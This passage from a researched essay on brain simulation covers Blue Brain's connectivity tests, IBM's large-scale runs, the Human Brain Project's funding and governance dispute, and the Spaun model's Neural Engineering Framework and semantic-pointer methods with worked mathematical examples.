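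This model allowed a better test of the method's most disputed step, inferring synapses from where branches touch. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung had criticized that step years earlier in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American. He pointed out that Blue Brain had no cortical connectome to work from, because none existed, so it assumed that axons and dendrites connect with some fixed probability wherever they touch. He added that biologists had already found exceptions to this rule, and that if the wiring was wrong, the simulation would be too.

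By the time of the larger model, electron microscopists had mapped the local wiring of small volumes of real cortex. Reimann and colleagues compared the model with these maps. For one major class of inhibitory neurons, those containing the protein somatostatin, overlapping branches were enough to predict which parts of their target cells they connect to. Two other inhibitory classes were more selective than overlap predicted, so the team had to add explicit targeting rules for them. They found no sign that excitatory neurons needed such rules.

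So Seung was right about some neurons, and the shortcut worked better than he expected for others. This matters for anyone who hopes to copy cortex without measuring all of it, because tracing a thousand neurons is much easier than tracing millions. But the team could only find where the shortcut failed by comparing it with wiring that someone else had measured.

A companion paper by Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry (Part II)*, covers the electrical behaviour of the enlarged model. Other researchers have used part of the model, with about 210,000 neurons, to study how a whisker flick produces the signals that electrodes pick up outside the brain. According to *Computational modeling reveals biological mechanisms underlying the whisker flick EEG* (2025), the timing of the firing in each layer closely matched recordings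 from living animals. The study also ran a second version of the circuit, with wiring that agreed better with the electron microscopy. This change was meant to make the circuit more realistic, unlike the changes in a rewired control, and the study included no task on which to compare the two versions' performance.

### "Mission accomplished"

The Blue Brain Project ended in December 2024, after almost twenty years of Swiss government funding. Its stated goal was to build the first biologically detailed reconstructions and simulations of the mouse brain, and to establish simulation as a branch of neuroscience alongside experiment and theory. The project announced success on a page of its website titled *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished*.

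The page defines "mission accomplished" narrowly, as overcoming most of the major obstacles to the semi-automated reconstruction of model mouse brains and parts of rat and human brains. The models are brain simulations, not whole brain emulations, because they combine average information about many animals instead of copying one mouse's brain, and they use simplified neurons in regions that researchers know less about.

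Another project page, *Blue Brain's Scientific Milestones*, goes further and describes a digital copy of the whole mouse brain. But the supporting papers that cover the whole brain deal only with its cell types and wiring. The detailed simulations that the project lists as tests against biological experiments are of particular regions, chiefly the cortex, the thalamus and the hippocampus, which is important for memory. Simulating a whole mouse brain that behaved like a real one would have been a much bigger achievement than any of these.

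According to EPFL's *Blue Brain at Neuroscience 2024* (2024), the project's outputs include nearly 300 publications, over 5,000 digitally reconstructed neurons, more than 100,000 electrical recordings and a petabyte of data. The Open Brain Institute, an independent non-profit foundation, took over this work in 2025 and offers virtual laboratories where researchers can modify simulated tissue and run their own experiments on it. The institute's prospects therefore depend on whether neuroscientists find the models useful, a more practical standard than whether the models resemble a brain in general.

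None of the 14 milestones on the project's list is a task that a model performed. The closest work to learning is a set of papers on plasticity. In 2022 the team published a rule in which the amount of calcium entering a synapse determines whether it becomes stronger or weaker. The Blue Brain Project reports that one set of parameters reproduced laboratory results from several types of excitatory neuron, which suggests that these neurons may share a single rule. A 2024 paper examined how such changes interact with the wiring of a larger network. This work is useful for studying the mechanism of learning, but synapses can change without a model learning to do anything, and nobody trained these circuits to recognise an object, choose an action or earn a reward.

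### Simulations built for size

Other groups tried to simulate as many neurons as possible, with much less detail in each. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics*, a 2022 review, credits the first attempt at a whole cortex to Eugene Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, who used 22 basic types of neuron with simplified branches. Their model produced brain-like rhythms on its own, but small differences in its starting state changed its later activity.

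The most famous of the large runs came from IBM in November 2009. The team, led by the computer scientist Dharmendra Modha, was working on a programme to develop brain-inspired chips for DARPA, the US defence research agency. Modha (2009) announced on his blog, in the section *Archives for 2009*, a simulation that exceeded the scale of a cat's cortex. It had 1.6 billion neurons and 8.6 trillion synapses, and it ran on 147,456 processors. Each neuron was modelled as a single point, and its connections followed statistics from studies of cat cortex. Unlike the synapses in Blue Brain's 2015 model, these could change with activity.

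Five days after the announcement, Markram wrote to IBM's chief technology officer. He called the work a scam and a hoax, and said it was "light years away from a cat brain", according to eWeek's *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*. His scientific complaint was that the neurons were far too simple. He was also a competitor. IBM had been his partner in Blue Brain, but the partnership soured after Modha started his own project at IBM, according to Scientific American's excerpt from Seung.

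Modha's own claims had been more modest than the headlines. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that he kept correcting journalists who wrote "cat brain" instead of "cat-scale". He wrote on his blog that the simulation did not behave like a cat, and that neuroscience could not yet explain how to wire up a cognitive system. He did claim that a stimulus spread through the model in a pattern very similar to one seen in real brains, and that the model alternated between active and quiet periods as a sleeping brain does. Blue Brain relied on the same kind of evidence. If lifelike waves of activity don't make IBM's network a cat brain, they can't do much to show that a more detailed model is a brain either.

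Seung argued that Markram's attack cast doubt on the whole enterprise, because anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and call the result brain-like. Blue Brain had no agreed criterion of success to set it apart from such simulations. It later tested its model against experiments, which partly answered Seung, since a model with badly wrong cells would probably have failed many of the tests. But the tests measured activity and anatomy, so a circuit could pass them all and still be unable to do anything a cat does.

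The IBM run won the Gordon Bell Prize, which rewards advances in high-performance computing. An official quoted in Berkeley Lab's *First Full-Scale Simulation of Cat-Size Cortex is a Gordon Bell Prize Winner* valued the run as a way to test the new machine's hardware and software. Larger and faster runs followed.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Seconds of computing per simulated second |
|---|---|---|---|
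| IBM, 40% of mouse scale, 2006 | 8 million | 50 billion | 10 |
| IBM, rat scale, 2007 | 56 million | 448 billion | 10 |
| IBM, cat scale, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 8.6 trillion | 100 to 1,000 |
| IBM, Blue Gene/Q, 2012 | 65 billion | 16 trillion | 388 |
| IBM, Sequoia, 2012 | about 530 billion | about 137 trillion | 1,542 |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.7 billion | 10.4 trillion | 2,400 |
| Fugaku, mouse cortex, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | about 32 |

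The speeds are only roughly comparable, because the models differ in level of detail and in time step. Modha's post gives a second figure for the cat-scale work, 83 times slower than real time.

The 2012 runs show that a large number of simulated neurons does not by itself produce cognition. Modha (2012) reported a simulation of 256 million "neurosynaptic cores", each a small block of about 250 simple neurons designed for a future chip. The team then simulated 2.084 billion cores on the Sequoia supercomputer, with about six times as many neurons as a human brain. In 2009 Modha had expected a human-scale simulation at close to real time to become possible in 2019. The Sequoia simulation passed the human number of neurons seven years before that date, but it ran at a fraction of real-time speed and produced no cognition.

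Researchers from Japan and Germany used 82,944 processors of Japan's K computer to simulate a network about 1% of the size of the human brain's. Simulating one second of activity took 40 minutes. The researchers connected the neurons at random and did not try to match the activity to brain data, because their purpose was to find the limits of the software and the machine.

Some recent simulations have tried to combine size with measured biology. In 2024 a group led from Fudan University in Shanghai described a simulation with up to 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses, running on 14,012 graphics processors. They based the large-scale connections on brain scans and adjusted the model until its activity resembled the signals from a scanner. The model also responded to input in a visual task. Its activity closely matched the scanner signals, but this is less impressive because the model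 was adjusted to produce that match. Each point in a brain scan also covers a great many neurons, so the scans can't show how those neurons connect.

In 2025, researchers at the Allen Institute in Seattle and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse cortex with fewer neurons but gave them branches and ion channels, which made the model closer to Blue Brain than to IBM's work. It ran on the Fugaku supercomputer and took about half a minute to simulate each second, which makes long experiments on a whole detailed cortex fairly practical. The team presented it as an advance in computing, and it did not perform a task.

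In 2009, IEEE Spectrum remarked that no one had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to sugar water. The fly network of Minnick and colleagues now reproduces that reaction with about 1/9,000 as many neurons as IBM's cat-scale model. It has measured connections all the way from taste cells to muscles. The giant simulations had nothing equivalent, and adding neurons would not have made up for that.

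### Whether it is fair to ask these models to think

Defenders of Blue Brain can argue that these criticisms apply the wrong standard, because the project built its models to combine scattered measurements and test hypotheses about tissue, not to think. There is good evidence for this defence. Fitting everything together exposed the low published cell densities and the underestimated synapse strengths, each of which a narrower study might have missed. Other groups have also built on the result. *Large-scale biophysically detailed model of somatosensory thalamocortical circuits in NetPyNE*, from 2022, describes one model that started from the 2015 reconstruction, and lists further studies that used the original to reproduce experiments or generate predictions.

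The defence works well for the scientific papers but badly for some of Markram's public statements, in which he set the goals that critics hold him to. In 2009 he forecast a simulated human brain within ten years. He also told IEEE Spectrum that he wanted a machine that would one day talk back to him and be conscious inside its supercomputer. He said it would search the internet to become more real, "Like a Pinocchio".

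If the models were never meant to perform tasks, their failure to perform any is weak evidence against the hybrid path. It would be stronger evidence if someone had given a circuit its missing inputs, a way to learn and a task, and it had still done nothing useful. The results should most disappoint people who expected function to emerge from detail without anyone designing for it. The project added cell types, branches and ion channels for almost twenty years, and the activity became more realistic, but none of its reported results show a circuit using information for a purpose.

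## The Human Brain Project: what was promised, funded and delivered

The Human Brain Project was Markram's attempt to extend Blue Brain's approach from rodent cortex to the whole human brain. In January 2013 the European Commission chose it as one of the EU's first two "flagships", ten-year research programmes with a headline budget of €1 billion each. The project ended in September 2023 without producing a simulation of the human brain, though some of its other results were useful.

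### The pitch

In Scientific American's *A Countdown to a Digital Simulation of Every Last Neuron*, written while six projects were still competing for the two awards, Markram predicted that a simulated human brain might be running by the end of the decade. As with Blue Brain, he didn't think scientists had to fully understand the brain before simulating it. He agreed with critics that nobody could measure the connections among 100 trillion synapses, and said his team would instead work out the rules by which a brain builds itself, such as which types of cell go where and how they connect, and have a supercomputer apply them. The team would start with a rodent brain as the template for a human one. He thought existing machines could simulate a rat's 200 million neurons in cellular detail, but a human brain would need computers about a thousand times faster, which he expected around 2020.

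Markram also proposed testing the virtual brain by connecting it to a simulated body in a realistic environment. Only then could researchers teach it skills and "judge if it is truly intelligent". A model of a newborn's brain would have to grasp the numbers one, two and three but no higher ones, as very young babies do. These were good criteria because a model could clearly fail them, but the project never built a virtual brain to test.

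The public heard mostly about a simulated brain, but the official documents put more weight on tools. The Human Brain Project's 2010 proposal promised the technologies "needed to simulate and understand the human brain". The first grant, as described by CORDIS, the EU's research database, was mostly for software and hardware. It committed the project to six computing platforms for purposes such as brain simulation, medical data and robotics, and mentioned emulating the brain's computational capabilities only as something the work would "ultimately" achieve. Many later arguments about whether the project succeeded stem from this difference between the public message and the contract.

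### Where the billion euros went

According to the European Commission's *Graphene and Human Brain Project win largest research excellence award in history* (2013), each winner was to receive €1 billion. Abbott (2013), in *Billion-euro brain simulation and graphene projects win European funds*, reported that the Commission would provide only half of this and the participants would have to find the rest. By the Human Brain Project's official launch in October, Medical Xpress (2013) reported an estimated budget of €1.2 billion.

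The second half of the money was supposed to come from national, regional and private funders. Researchers would apply for it, and those who succeeded would then ask the project's managers to admit them. Frégnac and Laurent (2014), who described this arrangement in *Where is the brain in the Human Brain Project?*, called the money "entirely hypothetical". The final figures in the European Office of Cyprus' *Final Human Brain Project Summit*, a repost of a Commission announcement, show that they were right to be doubtful.

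| Source of money | Expected in 2013 | Received by 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | about €500 million | €406 million |
| Partners | about €500 million | €201 million |
| Total | about €1 billion | €607 million |

The EU thus paid about four-fifths of its expected share, and the partners about two-fifths of theirs. The EU's money came in instalments, including €54 million for the first phase, €89 million for 2016 to 2018 (Nanowerk, *Human Brain Project receives 89 million euros from the European Commission*) and €150 million for the last three years (Forschungszentrum Jülich, *Human Brain Project announces new phase*, 2020). The project divided the total of €600 million among more than 500 scientists in fields from ethics to chip design, so only part of it went to simulating a brain.

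### The open letter

In spring 2014 the project's three-member executive committee, which included Markram, planned a second phase without the cognitive neuroscience sub-project, which meant losing 18 laboratories. On 7 July, neuroscientists from across Europe published the *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which argued that the project was "not on course" and asked the Commission to examine its science and management before renewing it. If a proper review proved impossible, they wanted the money to go to grants for individual researchers.

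The signatories also pledged not to apply for partnering projects, which were meant to bring in the other half of the budget. The letter began with more than 150 signatures. It had over 500 three days later, according to Science|Business' *Brainstorm* (2014), and more than 750 by September.

Frégnac and Laurent's article states the scientific objections most clearly. Both had joined the project, and Laurent had signed the letter. They argued that a large simulation makes little sense unless it is constrained by data and tests a precise hypothesis. The project had no detailed connectome to guide the wiring, no common format for combining data from different experiments, and no stated biological hypotheses. Supporters replied that biologists had once criticised the Human Genome Project too. Frégnac and Laurent answered that the genome project had well-defined goals and faced mostly technological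 obstacles. This distinction seems fair because geneticists could tell when they had finished a sequence, while nobody had agreed on how to tell when a simulated brain was finished or correct.

They also complained that the project was turning into "an expensive database-management project". This was consistent with their complaint that the simulation was too ambitious, because they thought the managers were collecting data and writing software while cutting the experiments that could test whether the models were right.

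The critics also objected to the governance, and even someone who admired Markram's science could have agreed with them. The Commission had given nearly all the power over a huge public project to one university, EPFL, and three principal investigators, two of them on its faculty. The graphene flagship, by contrast, put the leaders of all its sub-projects on its executive board and caused little controversy.

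The project's members said they were "saddened" by the letter and invited the signatories to a scientific discussion, according to New Electronics' *Human Brain Project responds to open letter*. The Commission said it was confident that the project would satisfy the objections.

### From one simulation to shared tools

In September 2014 the project's board of directors started a formal mediation. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024) reports that the mediation committee had 27 members from inside and outside the project. The committee recommended concrete goals achievable in the time available, fewer priorities, and the return of cognitive and systems neuroscience. It also wanted complementary models at different scales and a mission statement that described the project accurately.

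The board voted in February 2015 to replace the three-member executive committee with a larger body. Katrin Amunts, a neuroscientist at Jülich known for mapping the human brain, became scientific director in 2016. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports several more changes in senior management before 2020.

The project's official aim changed more slowly than its leadership. The grant for 2016 to 2018 still listed emulating the brain's capabilities as the ultimate goal, according to CORDIS. By the last phase, the project focused on brain networks, consciousness, artificial neural networks and an online platform called EBRAINS.

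EBRAINS, launched in 2019, gives researchers access to brain data, atlases, simulation software and supercomputers. By September 2023, it had about 8,500 users from some 1,500 institutions, though Pipa and colleagues warn that the user count may include people who logged in only once. In March 2023, the Commission rejected a €38 million application to keep the platform going. It reopened the call in June and eventually awarded the money for work until 2026.

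### Atlases and epilepsy models

The most widely useful scientific product is probably the human brain atlas. To make it, researchers cut donated brains into slices 20 micrometres thick, stained the cell bodies, scanned the slices, and reassembled the images in three dimensions by computer. They then drew boundaries between areas according to how the cells are arranged. The atlas now has over 200 maps. Because they combine data from several brains, each map gives the probability that a given point belongs to a particular area. Scientists used the atlas to identify six previously unknown areas in the prefrontal cortex. However, it doesn't map the brain's wiring and can't be run as a simulation. A companion model called BigBrain reconstructs one person's brain at nearly cellular resolution, but it doesn't include the wiring either.

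The epilepsy models do run, and they have a practical purpose. When drugs fail to control a patient's seizures, surgeons may try to remove the tissue where they begin, if they can find it. The project's software, The Virtual Brain, represents each region of the patient's brain as a single unit. In schematic form, its activity follows

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = F(x_i, \theta_i) + K \sum_j C_{ij}\, H(x_i, x_j)$$

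Here $x_i$ is the activity of region $i$, $F$ describes how the region would behave alone, and $\theta_i$ determines how easily the region goes into a seizure. $C_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from region $j$, estimated from a scan of the patient's nerve fibres. $H$ describes how one region affects another, and $K$ scales all these effects. The modellers search for values of $\theta_i$ that make the simulated seizures resemble recordings from electrodes in the patient's brain. Regions with high values are the likely sources of the seizures.

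This model copies the patient's large-scale wiring but no individual neurons or synapses, and it gets its most important numbers by fitting. It is therefore poorly suited to copying a mind, but it is a sensible tool for a surgeon who needs to know where to operate. A clinical trial called EPINOV began testing it in June 2019 and recruited 356 people at French hospitals. Pipa and colleagues were still waiting for the results in July 2024, yet in one place they describe the method as "validated through the EPINOV trial", which it can't have been without results. Even a good result would apply to the whole procedure, so it wouldn't show how much of the benefit came from the patient's own wiring and how much from the fitting.

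### SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS

The project also worked on computers for running simulations faster and with less energy. Speed matters a great deal for learning, because a supercomputer that needs five minutes to simulate one second would need about 300 days to simulate one day of experience.

SpiNNaker, a British design, is a digital machine built from large numbers of small ARM processors that send one another messages representing spikes. It updates its neurons every millisecond and runs in real time, which suits robots. BrainScaleS is partly analog: the voltages in its circuits behave like the voltages in neurons, so the machine doesn't have to calculate them step by step. It runs about 10,000 times faster than biological neurons.

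Both designs existed before the Human Brain Project. The project paid for much of the software that let outside researchers use them, and it supported a second generation of each. Several groups competed to run the same model of a small cortical circuit in real time, and SpiNNaker was the first machine to achieve important results. Groups using supercomputers and graphics processors later matched it with newer technology, so the advantage of brain-like hardware for this job didn't last. A spin-off company is selling SpiNNaker2 and has pilot projects with BMW and Infineon.

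These machines are useful to researchers, but they aren't evidence for the hybrid path. They run any network a programmer loads, copied from a brain or not, and running on a chip with artificial neurons doesn't make a network more capable of thought. The learning rules that researchers developed for the machines are more relevant to AI.

### Whether any of it showed cognition

Pipa and colleagues write that the Virtual Brain models "currently lack the capacity to represent functionally meaningful processes such as cognition". The best candidates for representing such processes come from the project's work on robots. The project built software that connects a brain model to a real or simulated body in a closed loop, roughly as Markram had wanted for his virtual brain. In one demonstration, a network based on the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, controlled a robotic arm. In another,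 a simulated hand learned to manipulate objects.

A model of the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex went further and did something that counts as cognition even on a fairly strict view. It learned a map of a space and a map of a task, and combined them to solve spatial alternation problems, in which an animal has to remember which way it went last time.

However, this model's builders began with a theory of what the two brain areas do, turned it into a network, and let the network learn, rather than reconstructing the tissue and finding that it could remember. The assessment also describes no rewired control for any of the robot models, so their success can't be credited to copied wiring. The models are evidence that ideas from neuroscience can help someone design a working system, which is a much weaker claim than the one Markram made in 2012.

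### The assessment and the critics

The Commission appointed five outside experts to write the assessment, four from universities in Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Ireland, and one from a neurotechnology company in Barcelona. They examined the project's achievements and management from October 2013 onwards. They were independent of the consortium, but all five had taken part in earlier official reviews of the project. They relied largely on those reviews, the project's own reports, and interviews with people inside it. They list no interviews with the scientists who signed the open letter or left the project, and the assessment would have been better with some.

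EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* calls the panel's conclusion "strongly positive". Its summary credits the project with a new style of digital neuroscience, more than 3,000 publications and 12 start-up companies. According to the chapters, which are more critical, the early research on cognition produced "no major breakthroughs", mainly because it made little use of the project's other resources. The work on brain-inspired AI was fragmented, and few of its results had reached EBRAINS. The robotics work lacked an overall strategy, and doctors and researchers made limited use of a platform for sharing medical data.

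Much of this matches what critics told Scientific American in 2023. Frégnac, who had remained a member, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain". Viktor Jirsa, a leader of the epilepsy work and a board member, said the robotics group still had no link to the clinical one. Neither the panel nor the critics think the project simulated or explained a whole human brain.

The project's defenders and critics disagree more about what it should have done than about what it did. On its closing web page, the Human Brain Project quotes a goal from 2012, to "lay the technical foundation" for a new kind of brain research, and says it has delivered. EBRAINS is a reasonable fulfilment of that goal. Fred Wolf, a theorist who left after signing the letter, expected a conceptual breakthrough from a ten-year project and saw none. The project can have met its 2012 goal without producing the breakthrough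 Wolf expected. But Markram's forecast of a cellular simulation within a decade was wrong, and defenders can't fairly use the 2012 wording to excuse it.

Some of the disagreements are factual. Pipa and colleagues say the project demonstrated that researchers can integrate several scales of the brain, while Frégnac says he doesn't see such integration. The project did connect The Virtual Brain to a simulator of spiking neurons, so examples of integration exist, but it never combined them into one model of the brain. The panel also says the project "responded in full" to the mediators, who had asked for a narrower focus. But its chapter on cognition lists studies from late in the project, on subjects such as personality and kidney disease, whose connection to the project's goals was unclear. The panel also describes the entire €607 million as EU funding, which overstates the EU's contribution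 by about €200 million.

### Bad management and unready science

Some of the project's problems would have hurt a project on any subject, and they have no bearing on whether a detailed copy of a brain would think. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who wasn't involved, doubts that the project would have won funding without "some kind of ridiculously ambitious goal". If he's right, the competition for funding encouraged the promise that later caused so much trouble. AMICOR's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015), a blog's copy of a magazine summary, also blames the funders in Brussels for poor oversight and putting politics ahead of science. The concentration of power at EPFL made the quarrel worse.

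On that question, the project provides less evidence than its size suggests, because it never built a human brain in cellular detail and connected it to a body. It does provide some evidence of how far away such an experiment was. The project replaced its bad managers in 2015 but still lacked the connectome it needed, and eight years later Pipa and colleagues judged that linking the brain's microscopic level to behaviour was "still in its early phase". Simulating the whole brain cell by cell also remained too expensive for most researchers.

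The models that came closest to being useful were those whose builders chose a purpose first. The epilepsy team, for example, could reduce a whole brain region to one equation because it knew what the surgeon needed to know.

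## Spaun: a model designed to perform tasks

Spaun's builders also chose a purpose first, which was to make a simulated brain that could perform tasks. Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada described the model in *Science* in 2012. Spaun has 2.5 million integrate-and-fire neurons, about 80 times as many as Blue Brain's first column. It has one fixed eye and one arm. The eye receives 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten or typed characters, and the arm, which has a simulated mass and length, draws the answers. Nearly everything in between consists of spiking neurons. Eliasmith (2023) says in a recorded talk, *How to build a brain*, that the exception was a small piece of the motor system.

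Spaun performs eight tasks in any order, and nobody changes the model between tasks. The experimenter chooses a task by showing Spaun the letter A and then a digit from 0 to 7. Most of the examples below come from the group's poster, *Spaun*, by Eliasmith, Bekolay and colleagues.

| Code | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Copy drawing | Draw this 2 in the same handwriting |
| A1 | Digit recognition | Write this digit in Spaun's own handwriting |
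| A2 | Gambling | Find the best of three slot machines as the odds change |
| A3 | List memory | Write back 0 1 5 8 7 3 |
| A4 | Counting | Start at 3 and count on 5 |
| A5 | Question answering | Give the second number in 0 1 5 8 7 3 |
| A6 | Rapid variable creation | 0014 becomes 14 and 0094 becomes 94, so what does 0074 become? |
| A7 | Pattern completion | 1, 11, 111; 4, 44, 444; 5, 55, ? |

### From a function to a set of synapses

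The group built Spaun with the Neural Engineering Framework, a method Eliasmith and Charles Anderson published in 2003. *BioSpaun* (Eliasmith, Gosmann and Choo, 2016) compares the framework to a compiler, the software that translates code into instructions a chip can run. The designer specifies a computation, and the framework generates a network of spiking neurons that approximates it.

The designer first decides that a group of neurons will represent a vector $\mathbf{x}$, which is a list of numbers. Each neuron $i$ gets a randomly chosen preferred direction $\mathbf{e}_i$, and its input current is

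$$J_i = \alpha_i\,(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}) + b_i$$

The dot product $\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results, so it is large when $\mathbf{x}$ points in the neuron's preferred direction. The gain $\alpha_i$ and the background current $b_i$ differ from neuron to neuron. The neuron's total input current determines its firing rate $a_i(\mathbf{x})$.

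To get information back out, the designer gives each neuron a decoder $\mathbf{d}_i$ and adds up the firing rates weighted by the decoders. The sum can estimate $\mathbf{x}$ itself or any chosen function $f(\mathbf{x})$:

$$\hat f(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i a_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

The best decoders are those that make the squared error as small as possible over all the values $\mathbf{x}$ might take. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact solution:

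$$\mathbf{d} = \Gamma^{-1}\Upsilon, \qquad \Gamma_{ij} = \int a_i a_j\,d\mathbf{x}, \qquad \Upsilon_j = \int a_j f(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x}$$

$\Gamma$ records how much the neurons' responses overlap, and $\Upsilon$ records how well each neuron's response lines up with the desired function.

Suppose a group has two neurons and represents one number $x$ between −1 and 1. The first fires $100x$ times a second when $x$ is positive and is silent otherwise. The second fires $100|x|$ times a second when $x$ is negative and is silent otherwise. Multiplying their firing rates by decoders of 0.01 and −0.01, respectively, and adding the results recovers $x$ exactly. If $x$ is −0.6, the second neuron fires 60 times a second, and the sum is −0.6. If both decoders are 0.01, the same spikes give 0.6, the absolute value of $x$. For the square of $x$, the best decoders are both 0.0075, which give 0.45 when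 $x$ is 0.6 instead of the correct 0.36. A larger group with more varied thresholds would approximate the square more closely.

The last step combines the decoders of one group with the preferred directions of the next. The weight from neuron $j$ in the first group to neuron $i$ in the second is

$$w_{ij} = \alpha_i\,\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{d}_j$$

The decoders then become part of the connection weights. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains that the designer computes the decoders before the network runs, and that during the run the neurons exchange only spikes and synaptic currents. A group of neurons can also connect to itself. If the chosen function returns $\mathbf{x}$, the group keeps driving itself toward its present state, which gives the model a memory that slowly fades.

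Spaun's designers chose the functions that determine its connection weights, whereas Shiu and colleagues set the weights in their untrained fly model from synapse counts.

### Semantic pointers and binding

The vectors in Spaun are called semantic pointers. Each is a compressed version of something larger, such as an image. The visual system reduces the 784 pixels of a picture to 50 numbers. The pointers are semantic because similar pictures get similar numbers. They are pointers because the model can use them to recover some of the detail they leave out.

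A list needs more than a pointer for each item. If the model just added the vectors for TWO and SEVEN, it couldn't tell 2 7 from 7 2. So it first binds each digit to a vector for its position, using an operation called circular convolution:

$$(\mathbf{a} \circledast \mathbf{b})_k = \sum_{j} a_j\, b_{(k-j) \bmod n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of entries in each vector, and "mod $n$" means that the count wraps around from the last entry to the first. In a toy example with four entries, let TWO be (2, 1, 0, −1) and SEVEN be (1, −2, 1, 0). Let the first position be P1 = (0, 1, 0, 0) and the second be P2 = (0, 0, 1, 0). With these position vectors, the formula simply rotates a digit's entries to the right, by one place for P1 and two for P2:

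$$\begin{aligned}
\text{TWO} \circledast \text{P1} &= (-1,\ 2,\ 1,\ 0)\\
\text{SEVEN} \circledast \text{P2} &= (1,\ 0,\ 1,\ -2)\\
\text{sum} &= (0,\ 2,\ 2,\ -2)
\end{aligned}$$

The four numbers in the sum now hold the list 2 7. To find the first digit, the model undoes the first binding by rotating the sum one place to the left, which gives (2, 2, −2, 0). This is TWO with a scrambled SEVEN still mixed in. Its dot product with TWO is 6, the same as TWO's dot product with itself, while its dot product with SEVEN is −4. The model picks the better match, a step that Joffe and Eliasmith (2025), in *Vector Symbolic Algebras for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, call clean-up. To find the second digit, the model rotates the sum two places to the left, which gives (2, −2, 0, 2). The dot product of this with TWO is 0, and with SEVEN it is 6.

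Real semantic pointers are much longer, and their position vectors mix all the entries instead of rotating them, so unbinding is only approximate. *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) objects that the resulting noise grows with the number of bindings and with each level of nesting. This is a serious problem for a theory of thought, since people can understand phrases nested several levels deep, but it is less of a problem for a theory of list memory, because people also make more mistakes on longer lists.

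Binding also lets Spaun pick up a rule from a few examples without changing any synapses. In task A6, it stores the first list as a vector $V_1$ and the answer as a vector $V_2$. It then computes the transformation from $V_1$ to $V_2$, $T \approx V_2 \circledast V_1^{-1}$, where $V_1^{-1}$ is the vector that undoes binding with $V_1$. It averages $T$ over the examples and applies the average to the new list.

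### Choosing the next step

The same neurons take part in many tasks, so something has to control where information goes. In Spaun, a simulation of the basal ganglia does this. The basal ganglia are structures deep in the brain that most neuroscientists think are involved in selecting actions. In *Dynamic Behaviour of a Spiking Model of Action Selection* (2010), Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith adapted the circuit from an earlier model by other researchers.

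Each possible action in Spaun has a utility, a number for how well it suits the situation. Suppose three actions have utilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5. The output neurons of the basal ganglia normally inhibit every action. One pathway excites all of these neurons by half the sum of the utilities, which is 0.8. Another pathway inhibits the output neurons for each action by that action's utility, leaving outputs of 0.5, 0 and 0.3. Only the second action is free from inhibition, so Spaun carries it out.

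This simple version fails when many actions have high utilities. With utilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the outputs are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and the circuit selects no action. The full circuit has an extra part that adjusts the balance, as the external globus pallidus may do in the brain.

The modellers took the time constants from measurements of real synapses and didn't tune them to get the right speed. Even so, the output neurons stopped firing about 15 milliseconds after an action's utility jumped, close to the 14 to 17 milliseconds that other researchers had measured in rats. *Dynamic Behaviour of a Spiking Model of Action Selection* predicts 34 to 44 milliseconds for a simple mental step and 59 to 73 for one that moves information between areas of cortex, while psychologists' models usually assume 50 for both.

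The circuit only picks the action with the highest utility. The designers wrote the rules that specify the actions. *Spaun* (Stewart, Choo and Eliasmith, 2012), a conference paper on a slightly smaller version of the model, lists the rules for digit recognition. One is roughly that if the image is a question mark and the current task is number 1, the model sends the contents of working memory to the motor system. The group then used the Neural Engineering Framework to turn the rules into synapses.

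### A list from image to drawing

For the list 4 3 2 6, the experimenter shows Spaun nine images: A, 3, an opening bracket, the four digits, a closing bracket and a question mark. Each image appears for 150 milliseconds, followed by a blank of the same length.

The A and the 3 put the model into its state for storing lists. When the handwritten 4 appears, the visual system compresses it to 50 numbers, and another group of neurons maps these onto the concept FOUR, which is the same however untidy the writing. The model binds FOUR to P1 and adds the result to a working memory in its version of the prefrontal cortex. After the last digit, this one group of neurons holds

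$$\text{FOUR} \circledast \text{P1} + \text{THREE} \circledast \text{P2} + \text{TWO} \circledast \text{P3} + \text{SIX} \circledast \text{P4}$$

The question mark changes which rule fits best, and the basal ganglia reroute information from storage to recall. The model unbinds P1, cleans up the result to FOUR, and looks up the motor pointer for writing a 4. The motor system expands this pointer into a series of points for the pen to pass through, and then into the forces that move the arm. The process repeats for each position in the list.

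### Scores and human-like errors

| Task | Chance | People | Spaun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit recognition | 10% | about 98% | 94% |
| Pattern completion | 13% | 89% | 88% |

The second row is less impressive than it looks. The human score comes from Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns, and it covers only the 5 of the test's 36 problems that require only working out a rule. Spaun solved number patterns of a similar form, and its 88% is an adjusted score meant to allow for differences between the tests. Eliasmith, in the book chapter *Building a Behaving Brain*, says Spaun performs "about as well as a human of average intelligence" on this task, which is a generous description given how little of the test was compared. The group reports average human performance on the full test for a separate model it built.

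Spaun's mistakes on the list memory task are more informative than its accuracy. Like people, Spaun remembers the first and last items of a list better than the middle ones. To imitate a group of volunteers, the researchers generated 40 versions of the model with different random neurons. They compared the results with human averages for each position in lists of four to seven items, and 17 of the 22 human averages fell within the model's 95% confidence intervals. If the model were exactly right and the human averages were precise, only about one should have fallen outside, rather than five, so the match is good but imperfect. The researchers had used human data to set how fast the model's memory fades, but those data came from experiments outside Spaun's eight tasks.

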